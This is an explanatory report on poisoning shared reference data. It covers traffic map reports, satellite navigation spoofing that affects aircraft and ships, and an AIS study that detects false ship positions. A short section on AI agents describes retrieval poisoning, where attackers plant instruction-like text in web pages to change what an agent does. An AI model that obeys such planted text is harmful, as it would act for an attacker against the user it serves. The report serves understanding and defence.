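# Poisoning the Shared Reference Data That Autonomous Systems Trust

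## Shared reference data and how it goes wrong

Reference data is information about the world that many systems read and treat as given. Examples include road maps, the timing signals from navigation satellites, the positions that ships broadcast to one another, and the encyclopedia articles and forum threads that AI systems search when they answer questions. Poisoning means deliberately putting false content into such data so that those who rely on it make mistakes.

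Machines use shared data because none of them can observe everything it needs. A car's cameras cover at most a few hundred metres of road, so they cannot detect a traffic jam thirty kilometres ahead that the car might leave the motorway to avoid. A ship's radar can detect another vessel but cannot identify it by name. A language model's training text ends at some date, so the model needs outside sources for anything later.

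The same limit makes the data hard to check. In *Establishing Trust in Crowdsourced Data*, a review of how platforms manage public contributions, Gheyas, Asghar and colleagues (2025) point out that the truth often can't be observed in real time and may stay unobservable for long periods. For example, a driver who relies on a map to learn about a traffic jam ahead can't yet see the road to check whether the map is right.

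### The path of a traffic jam

Reference data, such as a traffic jam shown on Google Maps, passes through five stages. Someone or something produces it, a service collects it, combines it with other readings and distributes the result, and a person or machine acts on it.

The phones in the stationary cars produce the data. Each phone uses satellite signals to work out its position, and therefore its speed. Google's *The bright side of sitting in traffic* (2009) introduced drivers to the idea of collecting these readings. Search Engine Land's *Google Now Using You To Provide Traffic Data To Maps* quotes its explanation that a phone with the feature switched on sends back anonymous data "describing how fast you're moving". Drivers also produce data when they tap the screen to report a crash or a closed lane.

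Google combines several kinds of data rather than just averaging speeds. Google's *Roads Management Insights concepts*, the documentation for a data product on road congestion, describes live phone data as the most critical source. An AI model merges it with historical patterns, built up from the same phones over time, and supplementary data from road authorities and drivers' incident reports. Estimates for short routes depend mostly on live readings, while those for the distant parts of long routes and for roads where few phones are reporting depend more on history. The incident reports go through a separate, simpler check. The app asks other users to confirm the hazard, and a report that nobody confirms normally expires, as McNeal (2026) explains in *Google Maps is flooded with incident reports that won't go away*.

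Google Maps colours roads green for normal traffic, yellow for a slowdown and red for a jam. Anyone with the map open can see these colours, and *Google Maps 101* (Lau, 2020) reported that people drove more than a billion kilometres a day with the app. Lau also describes the app automatically rerouting drivers around congestion they have not yet reached. A person can ignore this advice, but a program that schedules delivery vans may act on the same colours without anyone looking at them.

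Google aggregates and anonymises the readings before distributing them, so the recipient sees "red" but can't trace it to the phones that produced it. Cars that leave a road also stop producing readings on it, so a false report that empties a road probably also reduces the data that would have contradicted it.

### Three ways in

An attacker can forge the signal that a device measures. Even if a phone or ship's receiver works properly and its owner is honest, the forged signal gives it a false reading, which every later stage processes as usual. Satellite positioning is the main target of this kind of attack.

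An attacker can also create fake contributors, known as Sybil devices. A traffic service that relies on phone reports infers a jam when many phones move slowly, so one attacker running many fake phones can outweigh the real ones without forging any satellite signals.

The remaining way in is to edit the record through an ordinary account. OpenStreetMap (OSM), a free world map that many services copy, lets any registered user change a road, a building or a name, and Wikipedia works similarly. Vandals have used this access. But an edit leaves more of a trace than a phone reading. OSM groups each user's changes into permanent "changesets", as Gheyas and colleagues describe, and volunteers can inspect them afterwards.

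Attackers can do all of this without breaking into a server, because satellite receivers take signals from the open sky, the traffic service takes readings from any phone running the app, and the map takes edits from any account. Closing those channels would remove most of the data's value, because their openness makes the data cheap, wide in coverage and up to date.

The review by Gheyas and colleagues helps explain why the openness is so hard to police. It divides trustworthiness into accuracy (whether the data matches reality), reliability (whether repeated and independent observations agree) and credibility (whether the contributor has a good record). Platforms often cannot check accuracy live, so they rely on agreement and reputation, which are properties of the contributors rather than the road. Sybil devices exploit this by faking agreement.

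### Error, outage and poisoning

Reference data can be wrong without being poisoned. According to McNeal, a fault in Google Maps in October 2026 left incident reports on display for hours or days after they should have lapsed. Those reports may have been true once, and nobody set out to mislead. Poisoning also differs from a loss of service. Schenck (2026) reported in *Google Maps has fixed its traffic glitch* that a bug removed the traffic colours from Google Maps in July 2026. Drivers at least had a chance to notice that something was missing, whereas poisoned data keeps arriving and looks normal.

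From the outside, though, it can be impossible to tell poisoning from error. On 10 March 2026, Google Maps wrongly showed the southbound A3, a major German motorway, as closed near Wiesbaden for more than half a day. Large numbers of drivers left the motorway to look for detours, and the effect on the city's streets was worst in the rush hour, according to the City of Wiesbaden's *False Report Circulated for Hours*. Andreas Kowol, who heads the city's transportation department, complained that Google took hours to make a correction that should take minutes. The city's statement gives no cause. A software fault, a careless entry and a deliberate false report would all have looked the same to drivers and diverted the same traffic into Wiesbaden.

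The distinction between honest errors and poisoning matters more to whoever designs the defence. Honest errors tend to be scattered, so a service can often outvote them. If one phone in a hundred reports a wrong speed, the other ninety-nine outweigh it. A poisoner can concentrate false readings at the time and place where they will have the most effect. Using several sources doesn't help either if a common cause, meaning a single fault or attack, makes seemingly separate sources wrong together. Shared data is prone to this because so much of it depends on other shared data. For instance, the phone readings behind the traffic map depend on satellite positions.

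### How a receiver finds its position

Four global navigation satellite systems (GNSS) cover the Earth: the American GPS, the European Galileo, the Russian GLONASS and the Chinese BeiDou. All four work by timing signals. Each satellite broadcasts the time of transmission and data from which a receiver can compute the satellite's position at that moment. The receiver notes when the signal arrives and multiplies the delay by the speed of light to get the distance to the satellite. GPS satellites orbit at about 20,000 km, so the delay is around 0.07 seconds.

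If the clocks were perfect, a receiver could find its position from three satellites, since three distances fix three coordinates. Satellites carry atomic clocks, but receivers use cheap, less accurate clocks. Light travels about 0.3 metres in a billionth of a second (Clynch, 2003, *The Global Positioning System*), so a receiver clock that is one millionth of a second fast makes every satellite seem 300 metres too far away.

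What rescues the method is that the error is the same for every satellite. Leick, in *How do GPS devices work?*, explains the remedy, which is to treat the clock error as a fourth unknown and solve for it together with the position. For each satellite the receiver writes:

measured range = true distance + (clock error × speed of light)

In symbols, for satellite number i:

pᵢ = √[(x − xᵢ)² + (y − yᵢ)² + (z − zᵢ)²] + c·b

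Here pᵢ is the measured range, called a pseudorange because it contains error. The satellite's coordinates xᵢ, yᵢ and zᵢ come from its broadcast, and c is the speed of light. The unknowns are the receiver's coordinates x, y and z and its clock error b. Each satellite provides one equation, so solving for all four takes at least four satellites. Penn State's *The Pseudorange Equation* gives a fuller version, with terms for errors in the satellite's orbit and clock, atmospheric delays, reflections off nearby surfaces and receiver noise. In practice, receivers use every satellite in view and find the position and clock error that best fit all the measurements.

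Solving for the clock error, b, also gives a receiver the time to better than a microsecond. Cash machines, power grids and communications networks depend on this timing. A false solution can therefore give the wrong time as well as the wrong position.

The equation does not include who sent the signals, so any set of signals that agree with one another will produce a solution. The American military dealt with this by encrypting its own ranging code, and Clynch judged that a receiver using only that code had essentially no chance of accepting a counterfeit. The civil code is public, and most civil signals have long carried no proof of origin. Signed satellite messages have only recently begun to change that.

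### Jamming and spoofing

Satellite signals are very faint when they reach the ground, so they are easy to interfere with. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, distinguishes two kinds of deliberate interference. Jamming drowns out the signals, so the receiver cannot lock on to them and gets a degraded position or none. Spoofing sends counterfeit signals, so the receiver computes a false position or time.

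In the terms used above, jamming is a loss of service and spoofing is poisoning. EASA's corresponding terms are "outage" and "alteration". A jammed receiver will usually show that it has no fix, and the crew can turn to other instruments. A spoofed receiver keeps showing a position, so the crew has to detect the problem from other signs. EASA's list of these includes disagreement between navigation positions, an abnormal gap between ground speed and airspeed, shifts in the clock, and false warnings that the aircraft is close to terrain.

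Under EASA guidance for European operators, an airline may choose not to report jamming that had no effect on flight safety, because aircraft broadcasts already show authorities where jamming occurs. It should still report every spoofing event, because each one may show investigators something new about how a particular type of aircraft responds.

### What ships broadcast

Ships use the Automatic Identification System (AIS) to broadcast information about themselves by radio. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, requires it on all passenger ships, on ships of 300 gross tonnage and upwards on international voyages, and on cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage and upwards that don't make international voyages. The requirement took full effect at the end of 2004. According to IMO's *AIS transponders*, the message includes the ship's identity, type,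 position, course, speed and navigational status, and other ships and shore stations receive it automatically.

A large ship under way sends its position every two to ten seconds, depending on its speed and whether it is turning, according to the Government of Canada's *How does the Automatic Identification System work on board ships?*. The signal carries 20 to 40 nautical miles. Shore stations pick it up for traffic control, and satellites now collect it far out at sea.

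AIS began as a safety aid between ships. In December 2004 IMO's Maritime Safety Committee condemned the publication of AIS data on the web as a danger to ships and ports. Tracking websites still publish it, and analysts on shore now use it as a record of where the world's ships are.

That record consists of what ships report about themselves. Eriksson and Jeon's *How AIS works and what it does* explains that the position in the message comes from sensors on board. In practice, this means a GNSS receiver. An AIS position can therefore be falsified in two ways. Spoofing can deceive the receiver, so that an honest ship broadcasts a false position that its own crew may believe. Or someone can falsify the message itself while every satellite signal is genuine. The two can look alike on a tracking map.

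### How an AI agent reads the web

AI agents are language models that use tools over several steps on a user's behalf, and they get much of their current knowledge of the world from web pages. Fetching outside documents for a model to use in its answer is called retrieval. The model first writes a search query. A search engine matches the query against its index, a stored copy of pages that its crawlers gathered earlier, and returns a ranked list with short extracts. The agent's software fetches some of those pages, strips them down to text, and puts the text alongside the user's question in the model's context, the material from which the model produces its answer. The model then either answers or writes another query. A deep-research agent repeats this loop many times before it writes a cited report.

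All five stages apply here too, with a person typing a page instead of a phone measuring a speed. But the combining stage draws on far fewer sources. A red line on a busy motorway is based on data from many phones, whereas an agent's answer to an obscure question may be based on one page, because only one page covers it. Ranking is also a poor substitute for counting independent sources, since ten pages that copied the same claim can look like ten independent sources.

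Unlike a speed reading, a web page can contain sentences worded as instructions, and these reach the model as text in the same context as the user's request. An attacker can therefore plant text to try to change what an agent does as well as what it reports.

Much of what agents retrieve is user-generated content, such as Reddit threads and Wikipedia articles. An attacker can add to these pages with an ordinary account, as with OSM. The citations in an agent's report let a reader trace a claim to its page, but the page's author may have needed only a username.

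## False satellite positions in aviation

In September 2023, crews flying over northern Iraq began to report that navigation computers flagged the aircraft's position as uncertain, inertial units appeared to fail, and cockpit clocks showed the wrong time. Some crews could no longer navigate on their own and needed headings from a controller. One aircraft almost entered Iranian-controlled airspace without clearance, close to an active missile base.

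The crews had flown through GPS spoofing. (Aviation documents usually write "GPS" even where they mean GNSS in general.) OPSGROUP, a membership organisation of pilots, dispatchers and controllers, received about 20 reports from this first wave. In 2024 it brought together 950 people to study the problem, and its *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024) describes the effects system by system.

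### How a false fix spreads through an aircraft

An airliner's GPS receiver sends its position, speed and time to other equipment over a shared data link. OPSGROUP counted at least 16 essential systems that depend on GPS, and crews generally cannot isolate the receiver from all of them. Deselecting GPS in the flight management computer neither switches off the receiver nor protects the terrain warning system, though many pilots believed it did both.

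The flight management computer works out where the aircraft is and guides it along the planned route. It can use GPS, ground radio beacons and the aircraft's inertial units. Newer computers select whichever source reports the best accuracy, and a spoofed receiver can report excellent accuracy for a wrong position. A false position may also make the computer reject genuine beacons nearby, because it holds a list of beacon locations and discards any beacon too far away to be plausible.

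The error appears on the navigation display as a "map shift", which shows the aircraft in the wrong place. If the autopilot is following the route, it may then turn the aircraft to correct a deviation that does not exist, and the turn can be gentle enough for the crew to miss. Several crews told OPSGROUP that they had almost landed on the wrong parallel runway after a map shift.

An inertial unit should provide a check on GPS because it needs no outside signal. It measures acceleration and rotation to track the aircraft's movement from a known starting point, but its small errors accumulate, so the position drifts. From about 2010, manufacturers introduced "hybrid" units that use GPS to correct the drift, which also allows spoofed signals to corrupt the position. A hybrid unit still calculates a purely inertial position, which spoofing does not affect, but the flight management computer usually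 selects the hybrid position because it is normally more accurate. Spoofing can therefore make GPS and the hybrid unit give the same wrong position.

GPS spoofing does not affect older, self-contained inertial units in flight, but a crew can still give a unit a false starting point by aligning it on the ground with a spoofed GPS position. OPSGROUP noted alignment problems at Beirut, where aircraft were often spoofed before take-off.

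The aircraft's clock also gets its time from GPS, and spoofing has set it to dates in the past and far in the future. This disrupts the text messages that controllers and pilots exchange, because each message carries a time stamp. One of the two message networks rejects messages with time stamps that are too old or in the future, and may disconnect the aircraft. The other keeps working but may mark messages as delayed. Crews who lose the text link go back to voice radio, which reduces the number of aircraft a controller can handle.

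### False terrain warnings

OPSGROUP was most concerned about the terrain warning system. Its basic form measures height above the ground with a radio altimeter and does not need GPS. The enhanced form warns of hazards ahead by comparing the aircraft's position and GPS altitude with a database of terrain, obstacles and runways. A corrupted altitude can trigger an instruction to pull up when nothing is in front of the aircraft, sometimes long after the spoofing has ended.

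Pilots train to obey a terrain warning at once. *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), a guide by CANSO, the trade body of air traffic control providers, describes a case from April 2024. An aircraft in clear weather was at 1,800 feet and had permission to land when its terrain warning sounded. The crew climbed to 6,500 feet without clearance, although the published procedure for an abandoned landing there stopped at 2,000 feet. No other aircraft was above, and the crew landed safely on a later approach. CANSO also warns that a terrain alert takes priority over the collision-avoidance system, so a false one can suppress a valid warning about another aircraft.

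Repeated false alarms do damage more gradually, because crews who have heard many of them may hesitate over a real one. OPSGROUP feared that this would undo decades of work to stop pilots flying working aircraft into the ground.

### What controllers see

Aircraft broadcast their position to controllers and to one another through a system called ADS-B, which gets that position only from GPS. A spoofed aircraft therefore broadcasts its false position as reference data for others. Controllers with radar can notice when the broadcast position doesn't match the radar echo. But some radars and other ground tracking systems take their timing from GPS, so interference can degrade this check too.

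In 2024, controllers in one unnamed control region beside a conflict zone filed 2,653 reports of GNSS interference, according to CANSO. They classed 799 as spoofing and the rest as jamming. In 513 cases the crew needed headings from a controller. Aircraft strayed sideways from their clearance 41 times and climbed without coordination nine times, and one of those climbs brought two aircraft too close together at about 38,000 feet. So most encounters caused extra work but no immediate danger, though more than one was serious.

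### After the aircraft leaves the area

The effects of a false signal can last for hours after an aircraft has flown out of its range. This can happen because the receiver calculates each satellite's position from stored orbital data, which it replaces when they go out of date. If a spoofed signal has left false data that look more recent than the genuine broadcast, the receiver may keep them.

False stored data may make no difference at first, because the receiver can use genuine satellites for which it holds good data, and its position looks right. Over the next few hours those satellites set and others rise, including some for which the stored data are false. The receiver then measures a true range to a satellite but calculates the wrong location for that satellite, so it gets its own position wrong.

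Receivers check for consistency by leaving out one satellite at a time and looking for a solution on which the others agree. Engineers designed this check to catch a single faulty satellite, so it works poorly when several are wrong. An ordinary restart may not help either, because many receivers keep their stored orbits. OPSGROUP concluded that only a full reset makes a receiver trustworthy again, and heard of some units that had to go back to the manufacturer.

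OPSGROUP presented this sequence as a plausible scenario and pointed to a United Airlines flight from Delhi to Newark on 1 August 2024 as possible evidence. After spoofing early in the flight, the aircraft's broadcast track kept jumping until it reached the United States. The jumps fit a receiver that keeps restarting with a mixture of good and bad data, whereas a drifting inertial unit would have produced a smooth curve.

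An analysis of 397 transatlantic flights, all first spoofed over the Black Sea, gives better evidence of how common this is. SkAI Data Services, a Swiss flight-data company, provided the analysis, and Berz (2026) presented it for EUROCONTROL, Europe's air traffic management organisation, in *GNSS Vulnerabilities and Emerging Threats*. The analysis relies on a quality code that each aircraft broadcasts with its position. According to EASA, the code runs from 0 (the position could be wrong by more than 20 nautical miles) to 11 (good to within 7.5 metres). EASA treats 7 as the dividing line between good and bad.

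About 74% of the flights were broadcasting 7 or better once they had left the affected area. Others recovered at various points over Europe. About 10%, or some 40 aircraft, had crossed most of the continent and were still broadcasting 0 when they entered oceanic airspace.

Even 74% is probably too high, because the code reflects the aircraft's own estimate of its accuracy, and a contaminated receiver can appear healthy for a while. The sample also covers only one route pattern. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, found similar results in a much larger sample of about 370,000 flights. Its *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that receivers exposed to interference took more than 30 minutes to recover in a significant number of cases.

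Recovery matters over the Atlantic because controllers there space aircraft according to how precisely each can navigate and report its position. An aircraft that arrives without GPS needs more room around it, and controllers often move it to a lower altitude, where it burns more fuel. One oceanic control centre told OPSGROUP that the share of its traffic with GPS failures had risen from 1% in January 2024 to 3% in June.

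### How many flights

The published totals differ widely, mostly because they measure different things. In its annual safety report, IATA (2026) stated that jamming incidents reported to its Incident Data eXchange rose by 67% between 2023 and 2025, and spoofing incidents by 193%. These are two-year increases, not annual growth rates, and they don't show the share of flights affected.

IATA also runs a database of readings that aircraft record automatically, so it does not depend on anyone filing a report. Losses of GPS signal in this database rose from 39.9 per 1,000 flights in 2023 to 56.1 in 2024 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025, an increase of about 43% over two years, nearly all of it in 2024. This measure detects jamming better than spoofing, because a spoofed receiver may never lose its signal. IATA is still developing a way to identify spoofing in these data.

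Earlier IATA percentages are hard to reconcile with the new ones. AIN (2025), an aviation news service, reported a 220% rise in signal-loss events between 2021 and 2024, based on the same aircraft recordings. The rate per flight only doubled in that time, so much of the 220% probably came from a growing number of recorded flights. Nigerian NewsDirect (2025) quoted IATA's director general as saying that spoofing incidents rose 500% from 2023 to 2024. Combined with the 193% rise from 2023 to 2025, that would mean reported spoofing halved in 2025, but it is at least as likely that IATA changed how it counted.

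OPSGROUP reported an estimated 41,000 spoofed flights between 15 July and 15 August 2024. Zurich University of Applied Sciences and SkAI Data Services produced the estimate by running detection algorithms on the positions that aircraft broadcast worldwide. The estimate includes flights whose crews did not notice or report the spoofing, but it misses some others, so OPSGROUP warned that the true number could be much higher.

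In the same data, the daily average rose from about 300 spoofed flights in January 2024 to about 1,500 by August. CANSO cites OPSGROUP for a figure of more than 3,000 a day in August, but OPSGROUP's own report gives about 1,500. Analysts could identify the region where the spoofing began for 17,000 of the 41,000 flights. The airspace around Cyprus had the most, with 5,655.

A fourth figure, 6,000 spoofing events reported to EASA, is less well sourced. Aviation Week's *Spoofing* attributes it to Simon Innocent, a manager at Honeywell, which makes navigation equipment and is developing defences against spoofing. Innocent said that EASA had recorded the events in 2024, a quarter of them during approach. *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026), a summary of the article by the RNT Foundation, which campaigns for alternatives to GPS, gives the year as 2025. The article is the better guide to what Innocent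 said, so the year is probably 2024. If a quarter of the events did happen during approach, many crews deal with false positions when they are low, busy and close to other aircraft.

### How much goes unreported

Pilots report only a small part of the interference. Berz found that they reported between 2.6% and 8.1% of the jamming and spoofing events that monitoring systems detected each month from December 2025 to May 2026, or roughly one report for every 12 to 38 events. Innocent estimated a higher ratio, with 50 occurrences for each one reported.

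These ratios help explain how counts of 6,000 pilot reports in a year and 41,000 spoofed flights in a month could both be accurate. If each report stood for 12 to 38 events, the real number for the year would be between 74,000 and 230,000. This is only a rough check, since Berz's ratio mixes jamming with spoofing and pilots may report spoofing more readily.

The ratio also changed about threefold within the six months. A shift in reporting habits as large as the one Berz measured could produce IATA's 193% rise in reported spoofing, a near-tripling, with no increase in actual spoofing. The aircraft recordings and broadcast data show that interference did grow, especially during 2024, but the reports alone could not establish by how much.

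Crews have understandable reasons not to file reports. Many now meet interference on every trip, and CANSO notes that airlines have no uniform procedure for reporting it. Some crews never notice it. EASA's guidance, described in the previous section, also lets airlines skip harmless jamming. The reports therefore overrepresent serious events. A pilot who abandons a landing will probably report it, while one whose map flickers during cruise may not. Events on approach may therefore make up less than a quarter of all spoofing.

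### The crash near Ruidoso

On 14 May 2026 an air ambulance, a Beechcraft King Air, hit a mountain ridge in New Mexico while flying to Ruidoso at night, killing all four people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, published a preliminary report in June. FlightSafety's *GNSS Interference* quotes the NTSB's statement that the United States military was conducting GPS jamming "that encompassed the area around the accident" at the time.

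*GPS jamming active when King Air struck mountain*, from the American pilots' association AOPA, follows the report's timeline. Just after midnight, the crew told the controller that they had lost GPS and asked for a heading. Controllers asked the military to stop jamming, and by 12:07 the aircraft's broadcasts had returned to normal. A minute later, the crew said they could see Ruidoso, and the controller cleared them for a visual approach. At 12:10, controllers told the military that jamming could resume. The aircraft struck the ridge at 12:15.

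The NTSB described jamming, not spoofing, and nothing in its account suggests that the crew received a false position. Its preliminary report sets out early facts and does not determine a cause. AOPA went further than the investigators had, saying the crash was apparently the first fatal accident in which GPS interference was a factor. Investigators will also need to weigh the moonless night, the airport's out-of-service automatic weather broadcast, and the crew's change to a visual approach before the crash.

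### Bystanders, for the most part

OPSGROUP attributed nearly all the spoofing that affected airliners to military units trying to mislead drones, guided weapons or ships. Airliners cruising nearby receive the same signals. OPSGROUP found no example of a direct attack on a civil aircraft. IATA also names armed forces as the most significant source of deliberate interference with civil aviation.

Events in the Black Sea support this account. In August 2024 Ukraine destroyed a disused oil rig that, according to its navy, Russian forces had been using to spoof ships' satellite positions. Spoofing of aircraft in the area then fell significantly.

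Todd Humphreys, who studies GNSS security at the University of Texas, disputes that all the interference is accidental spillover. He argues that some of what comes from Kaliningrad and the Estonian border is too far from the fighting to be defensive. In the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Interference in European Skies* (2025), he says that some of the methods seem designed to disrupt Western aviation. The same page cites a report to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, in which six European states counted almost 123,000 affected flights. Humphreys's claim is compatible with OPSGROUP's finding, since a state could try to disrupt air traffic in general without targeting particular aircraft. But intent is hard to infer from a signal, and OPSGROUP's finding dates from September 2024.

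The affected areas move with the conflicts. On 25 November 2026 EASA listed 43 control regions with signs of interference in the previous week. Ankara's was first on the list, and six showed signs of spoofing, including those covering Yangon, Lahore and the United Arab Emirates. Interference can also have an ordinary local cause. In 2022 an unauthorised transmitter disrupted GNSS for aircraft near Denver, according to the American business aviation association, NBAA (2026).

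### What the authorities have done

ICAO adopted a policy on GNSS interference at its 2022 assembly and updated it at its 2025 assembly with a resolution that urges states to act. It has also asked states to keep enough ground beacons working as a backup. But ICAO cannot force governments to comply, and IATA complains that some states continue to jam and spoof civil aviation.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a safety alert to airlines on 25 January 2024, according to CANSO's *GNSS Interference Intentional GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Presentations* (2024). In March 2026, the FAA published a heavily revised guide for pilots, operators and equipment makers. According to NBAA, the guide covers trends, effects on aircraft systems, suggested pilot procedures and training.

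EASA's main advice is in a safety bulletin that it first published in March 2022. Many documents still refer to Revision 3, of July 2024, but EASA (2026) published Revision 4 on 3 July 2026. The new version adds standard radio wording for pilots and controllers, training requirements, and advice on the tablets crews carry. It also asks control centres to make sure they have enough capacity for the extra work.

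A letter from ministers of 13 EU states in June 2025 led to a wider European plan, EASA and EUROCONTROL's *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026). The plan assumes that interference will continue for the foreseeable future. It aims to contain the threat for at least three years through training, common procedures and better monitoring, because no technical fix can reach every type of aircraft quickly.

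Engineers are drafting a new standard that would require receivers to recover after leaving the affected area. About a tenth of the 397 transatlantic flights still had failing receivers when they reached the ocean. The planners expect the draft to pass public consultation in 2026 or 2027, after which manufacturers would have to build the receivers and airlines would have to install them. Signed satellite messages could also let receivers reject some counterfeits. For now, the main protection is a crew that recognises a false position and a controller who can offer a heading.

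## False ship positions, measured across 367,000 vessels

On 10 May 2025 the 304-metre container ship MSC Antonia ran aground near the Eliza Shoals, off the Saudi port of Jeddah, at the end of a voyage from Sudan. Its displays had begun to show false positions that made the ship appear to have jumped hundreds of miles south and set off in a new direction, according to *When GPS Lies at Sea*, a Georgia Tech article by the cybersecurity researcher Anna Raymaker. Nobody was hurt, but the salvage took more than five weeks.

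The day before, UK Maritime Trade Operations (UKMTO), a British office that relays security warnings to merchant ships, had passed on several reports of GPS interference in the Red Sea. *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding* (Schuler, 2025) reports that the tracking company Pole Star Global reviewed the ship's data and concluded that fake signals had given the crew a false position. Windward, which sells maritime data analysis, and Lloyd's List Intelligence reached similar conclusions. Pole Star called the interference "jamming", as many people in shipping do, but it described spoofing.

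These companies all worked from tracking data. The ship's operator, MSC, had not confirmed the cause when Inside GNSS published *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing*, and the shipping association BIMCO writes only that a ship "allegedly" ran aground after spoofing. Spoofing very probably contributed, but how much depends on what the bridge team did once the position jumped, which tracking data can't show.

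### From the receiver to every screen

A ship's GNSS receiver supplies the ship's position to several other systems. In May 2025, JMIC (2025), a naval coalition's information centre for merchant shipping, reported that interference near the Strait of Hormuz was disturbing four of them: the electronic chart, the radar's aid for plotting other ships, AIS and the distress radio. An officer who compares the chart with the AIS unit is therefore comparing two copies of the same false position. A distress call might also give rescuers the wrong position.

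Crews can spot some false positions at once, such as one on an airport runway, but a steady, straight track across open water is much harder to recognise as false. Large ships need one to two nautical miles to stop or turn substantially, so a few minutes of doubt near a shoal can be enough to put one aground. Todd Humphreys estimates in Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can’t trust their navigation screens* that ships' receivers are about 15 years out of date.

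AIS then broadcasts the false position to everyone else. Humphreys considers this the greater danger in the Strait of Hormuz, where 130 to 150 ships pass on an average day through a channel 21 miles wide at its narrowest. An experienced crew can work out its own position by eye and radar, but its electronic chart may still show hundreds of other ships in the wrong places.

People on shore had the same problem with the MSC Antonia. Riviera, a shipping news service relying on the ship's AIS, placed the wreck about 100 nautical miles south of Jeddah. A casualty notice from the claims firm WK Webster (2025) put it about 20 nautical miles northwest of the city. The ship's AIS track also jumped to about 80 km inland, according to Maritime Risk International's *Spoofing grounding* (2025). The broadcasts remained unreliable for weeks. Lloyd's List checked the vessel's location using a satellite image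 from 16 June, which showed a ship of the right size at a berth in Jeddah (*MSC ship sails through Bab el Mandeb for first time*).

### The data

*She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, 2026), published in September 2026 by a team at the Georgia Institute of Technology, reports the first worldwide measurement of how common false ship positions are. The team used AIS messages that the company Spire Global had collected by satellite and from ground stations between late November 2024 and early February 2025.

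The paper's headline figure is more than 367,000 vessels, although its description of the data gives 379,416. The difference may come from base stations and permanently moored transmitters, which the team removed before the analysis. Each identity number counts as one vessel, so two ships that share a number are counted once.

Because AIS holds only what ships report about themselves, the team had to look for reports that could not be true.

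### Finding impossible movement

Ships are heavy and change speed slowly, so a ship's position a few minutes from now is easy to predict. The researchers used a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking moving objects from imperfect measurements. For each ship it keeps an estimate of the latitude φ, the longitude λ and the rate at which each is changing, v_φ and v_λ. It assumes that the ship holds its course and speed, so after a time Δt the predicted position is:

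φ′ = φ + v_φ · Δt

λ′ = λ + v_λ · Δt

When the next AIS message arrives, the filter calculates the distance between the predicted and reported positions. It then moves its estimate part of the way towards the reported position, depending on how much error the researchers expect in the prediction and in the measurement. If more than seven minutes pass without a message, the filter restarts, because an old prediction is unreliable. Over 92% of the gaps between messages were shorter than seven minutes.

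A report counts as a violation if it fails any of three tests:

- It places the ship on land, with a 1 km margin around mapped water.
- It lies more than 5 km from the predicted position.
- It implies a speed above 60 knots.

The limits are generous. Container ships typically have design speeds of 19 to 25 knots, and fast patrol boats reach 35 to 45. Reflected signals, timing errors and solar storms can shift a position by up to several hundred metres, far less than 5 km.

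A ship travelling at 20 knots (about 37 km/h) covers about 1.9 km in three minutes, so the filter predicts its next position that far along its course. If a message three minutes later places the ship 12 km from its last position, it would have had to travel at 240 km/h (about 130 knots). That is more than twice the limit, so the message fails the speed test. It also fails the 5 km test, because even a jump straight ahead would put the ship about 10 km from its predicted position.

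A single report that fails a test could be a glitch, so the researchers recorded an "episode" only when at least 70% of the reports in a 30-minute window failed, and ended it only after two hours without a violation.

### Why it matters that ships agree

An impossible track isn't enough to identify its cause. The transponder that broadcasts AIS may be faulty. Two ships may be using the same identity number, so the track seems to jump between them. The crew may be falsifying the broadcast, which the researchers call self-spoofing. Or someone may be spoofing the whole area, in which case the crew is a victim.

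Only area-wide spoofing makes unrelated ships show false positions at the same time and place. Suppose a fault gives each ship a 1-in-1,000 chance of an impossible track in a given hour. If the faults are independent, the chance that five particular ships near each other all have one in the same hour is 1 in 1,000 to the fifth power, or one in a thousand trillion. A single counterfeit signal can easily affect all five.

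To find such groups, the researchers drew a line for each episode from the last credible position before it to the first one after it, and marked the points where lines from different ships crossed. A clustering program grouped points within 50 km of one another, roughly the distance at which a ship could receive a signal from a ground transmitter. The researchers discarded ships that never overlapped with others and kept only groups that recurred over time.

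The crews of several ships could in principle agree to falsify their positions. This is unlikely in the typical group, whose ships sailed under a median of 30 national flags and were of five types. Crews working for different owners would all have to falsify their positions in the same way at the same moment.

Raymaker and colleagues had already established that the reports were impossible. They used agreement only to decide what had caused the reports, whereas a traffic service treats it as a sign that reports are true.

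Under this rule, the study labels a ship "self-spoofed or faulty" if it is the only one whose position is wrong. If an attacker deceived just one ship, the victim would be in the same category as ships that lie about their position.

### The 31 zones

The researchers found 17,936 episodes on 2,663 vessels, about 0.7% of those in the data. Together the episodes lasted 31,328 hours. The median episode lasted 40 minutes, but 68 lasted more than a day. Just over half of the affected ships had a single episode, while 8% had twenty or more.

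Clustering produced 31 persistent zones, which the researchers graded by the strength of the evidence for spoofing.

| Grade | Zones | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Corroborated by outside reports | 13 | Black Sea (4), East Asian seas (6), Red Sea, Gaza coast, Strait of Hormuz |
| Strong pattern, no outside reports | 9 | North Sea and Baltic (5), Gulf of Mexico, Panama Canal, Canary Islands, Caspian Sea |
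| Suggestive | 9 | Chinese and Russian rivers (7), Celtic Sea, Adriatic |

The 22 zones in the top two grades have strong evidence of spoofing. In 11 zones the false tracks were mostly circles, which analysts call "crop circles", and in 14 they were mostly straight lines. A ship can appear to circle while it sits still, because the circle exists only in the counterfeit signal.

The Black Sea had the most activity, with at least 902 affected ships, including the cruise ship Astoria Grande, whose track off Sochi was almost unreadable. Near Gaza, dozens of ships appeared to jump to an airport in Jordan. The researchers suggest that this was a side effect of air defence. They reason that a ship's crew would never believe such a position, and that the real targets were probably drones or missiles. That would match what OPSGROUP found for airliners. The researchers also observed that the activity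 peaked during escalations in the Gaza war, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Their timeline marks nine escalations in about ten weeks, so a peak on almost any date would have fallen close to one.

### How far to trust the count

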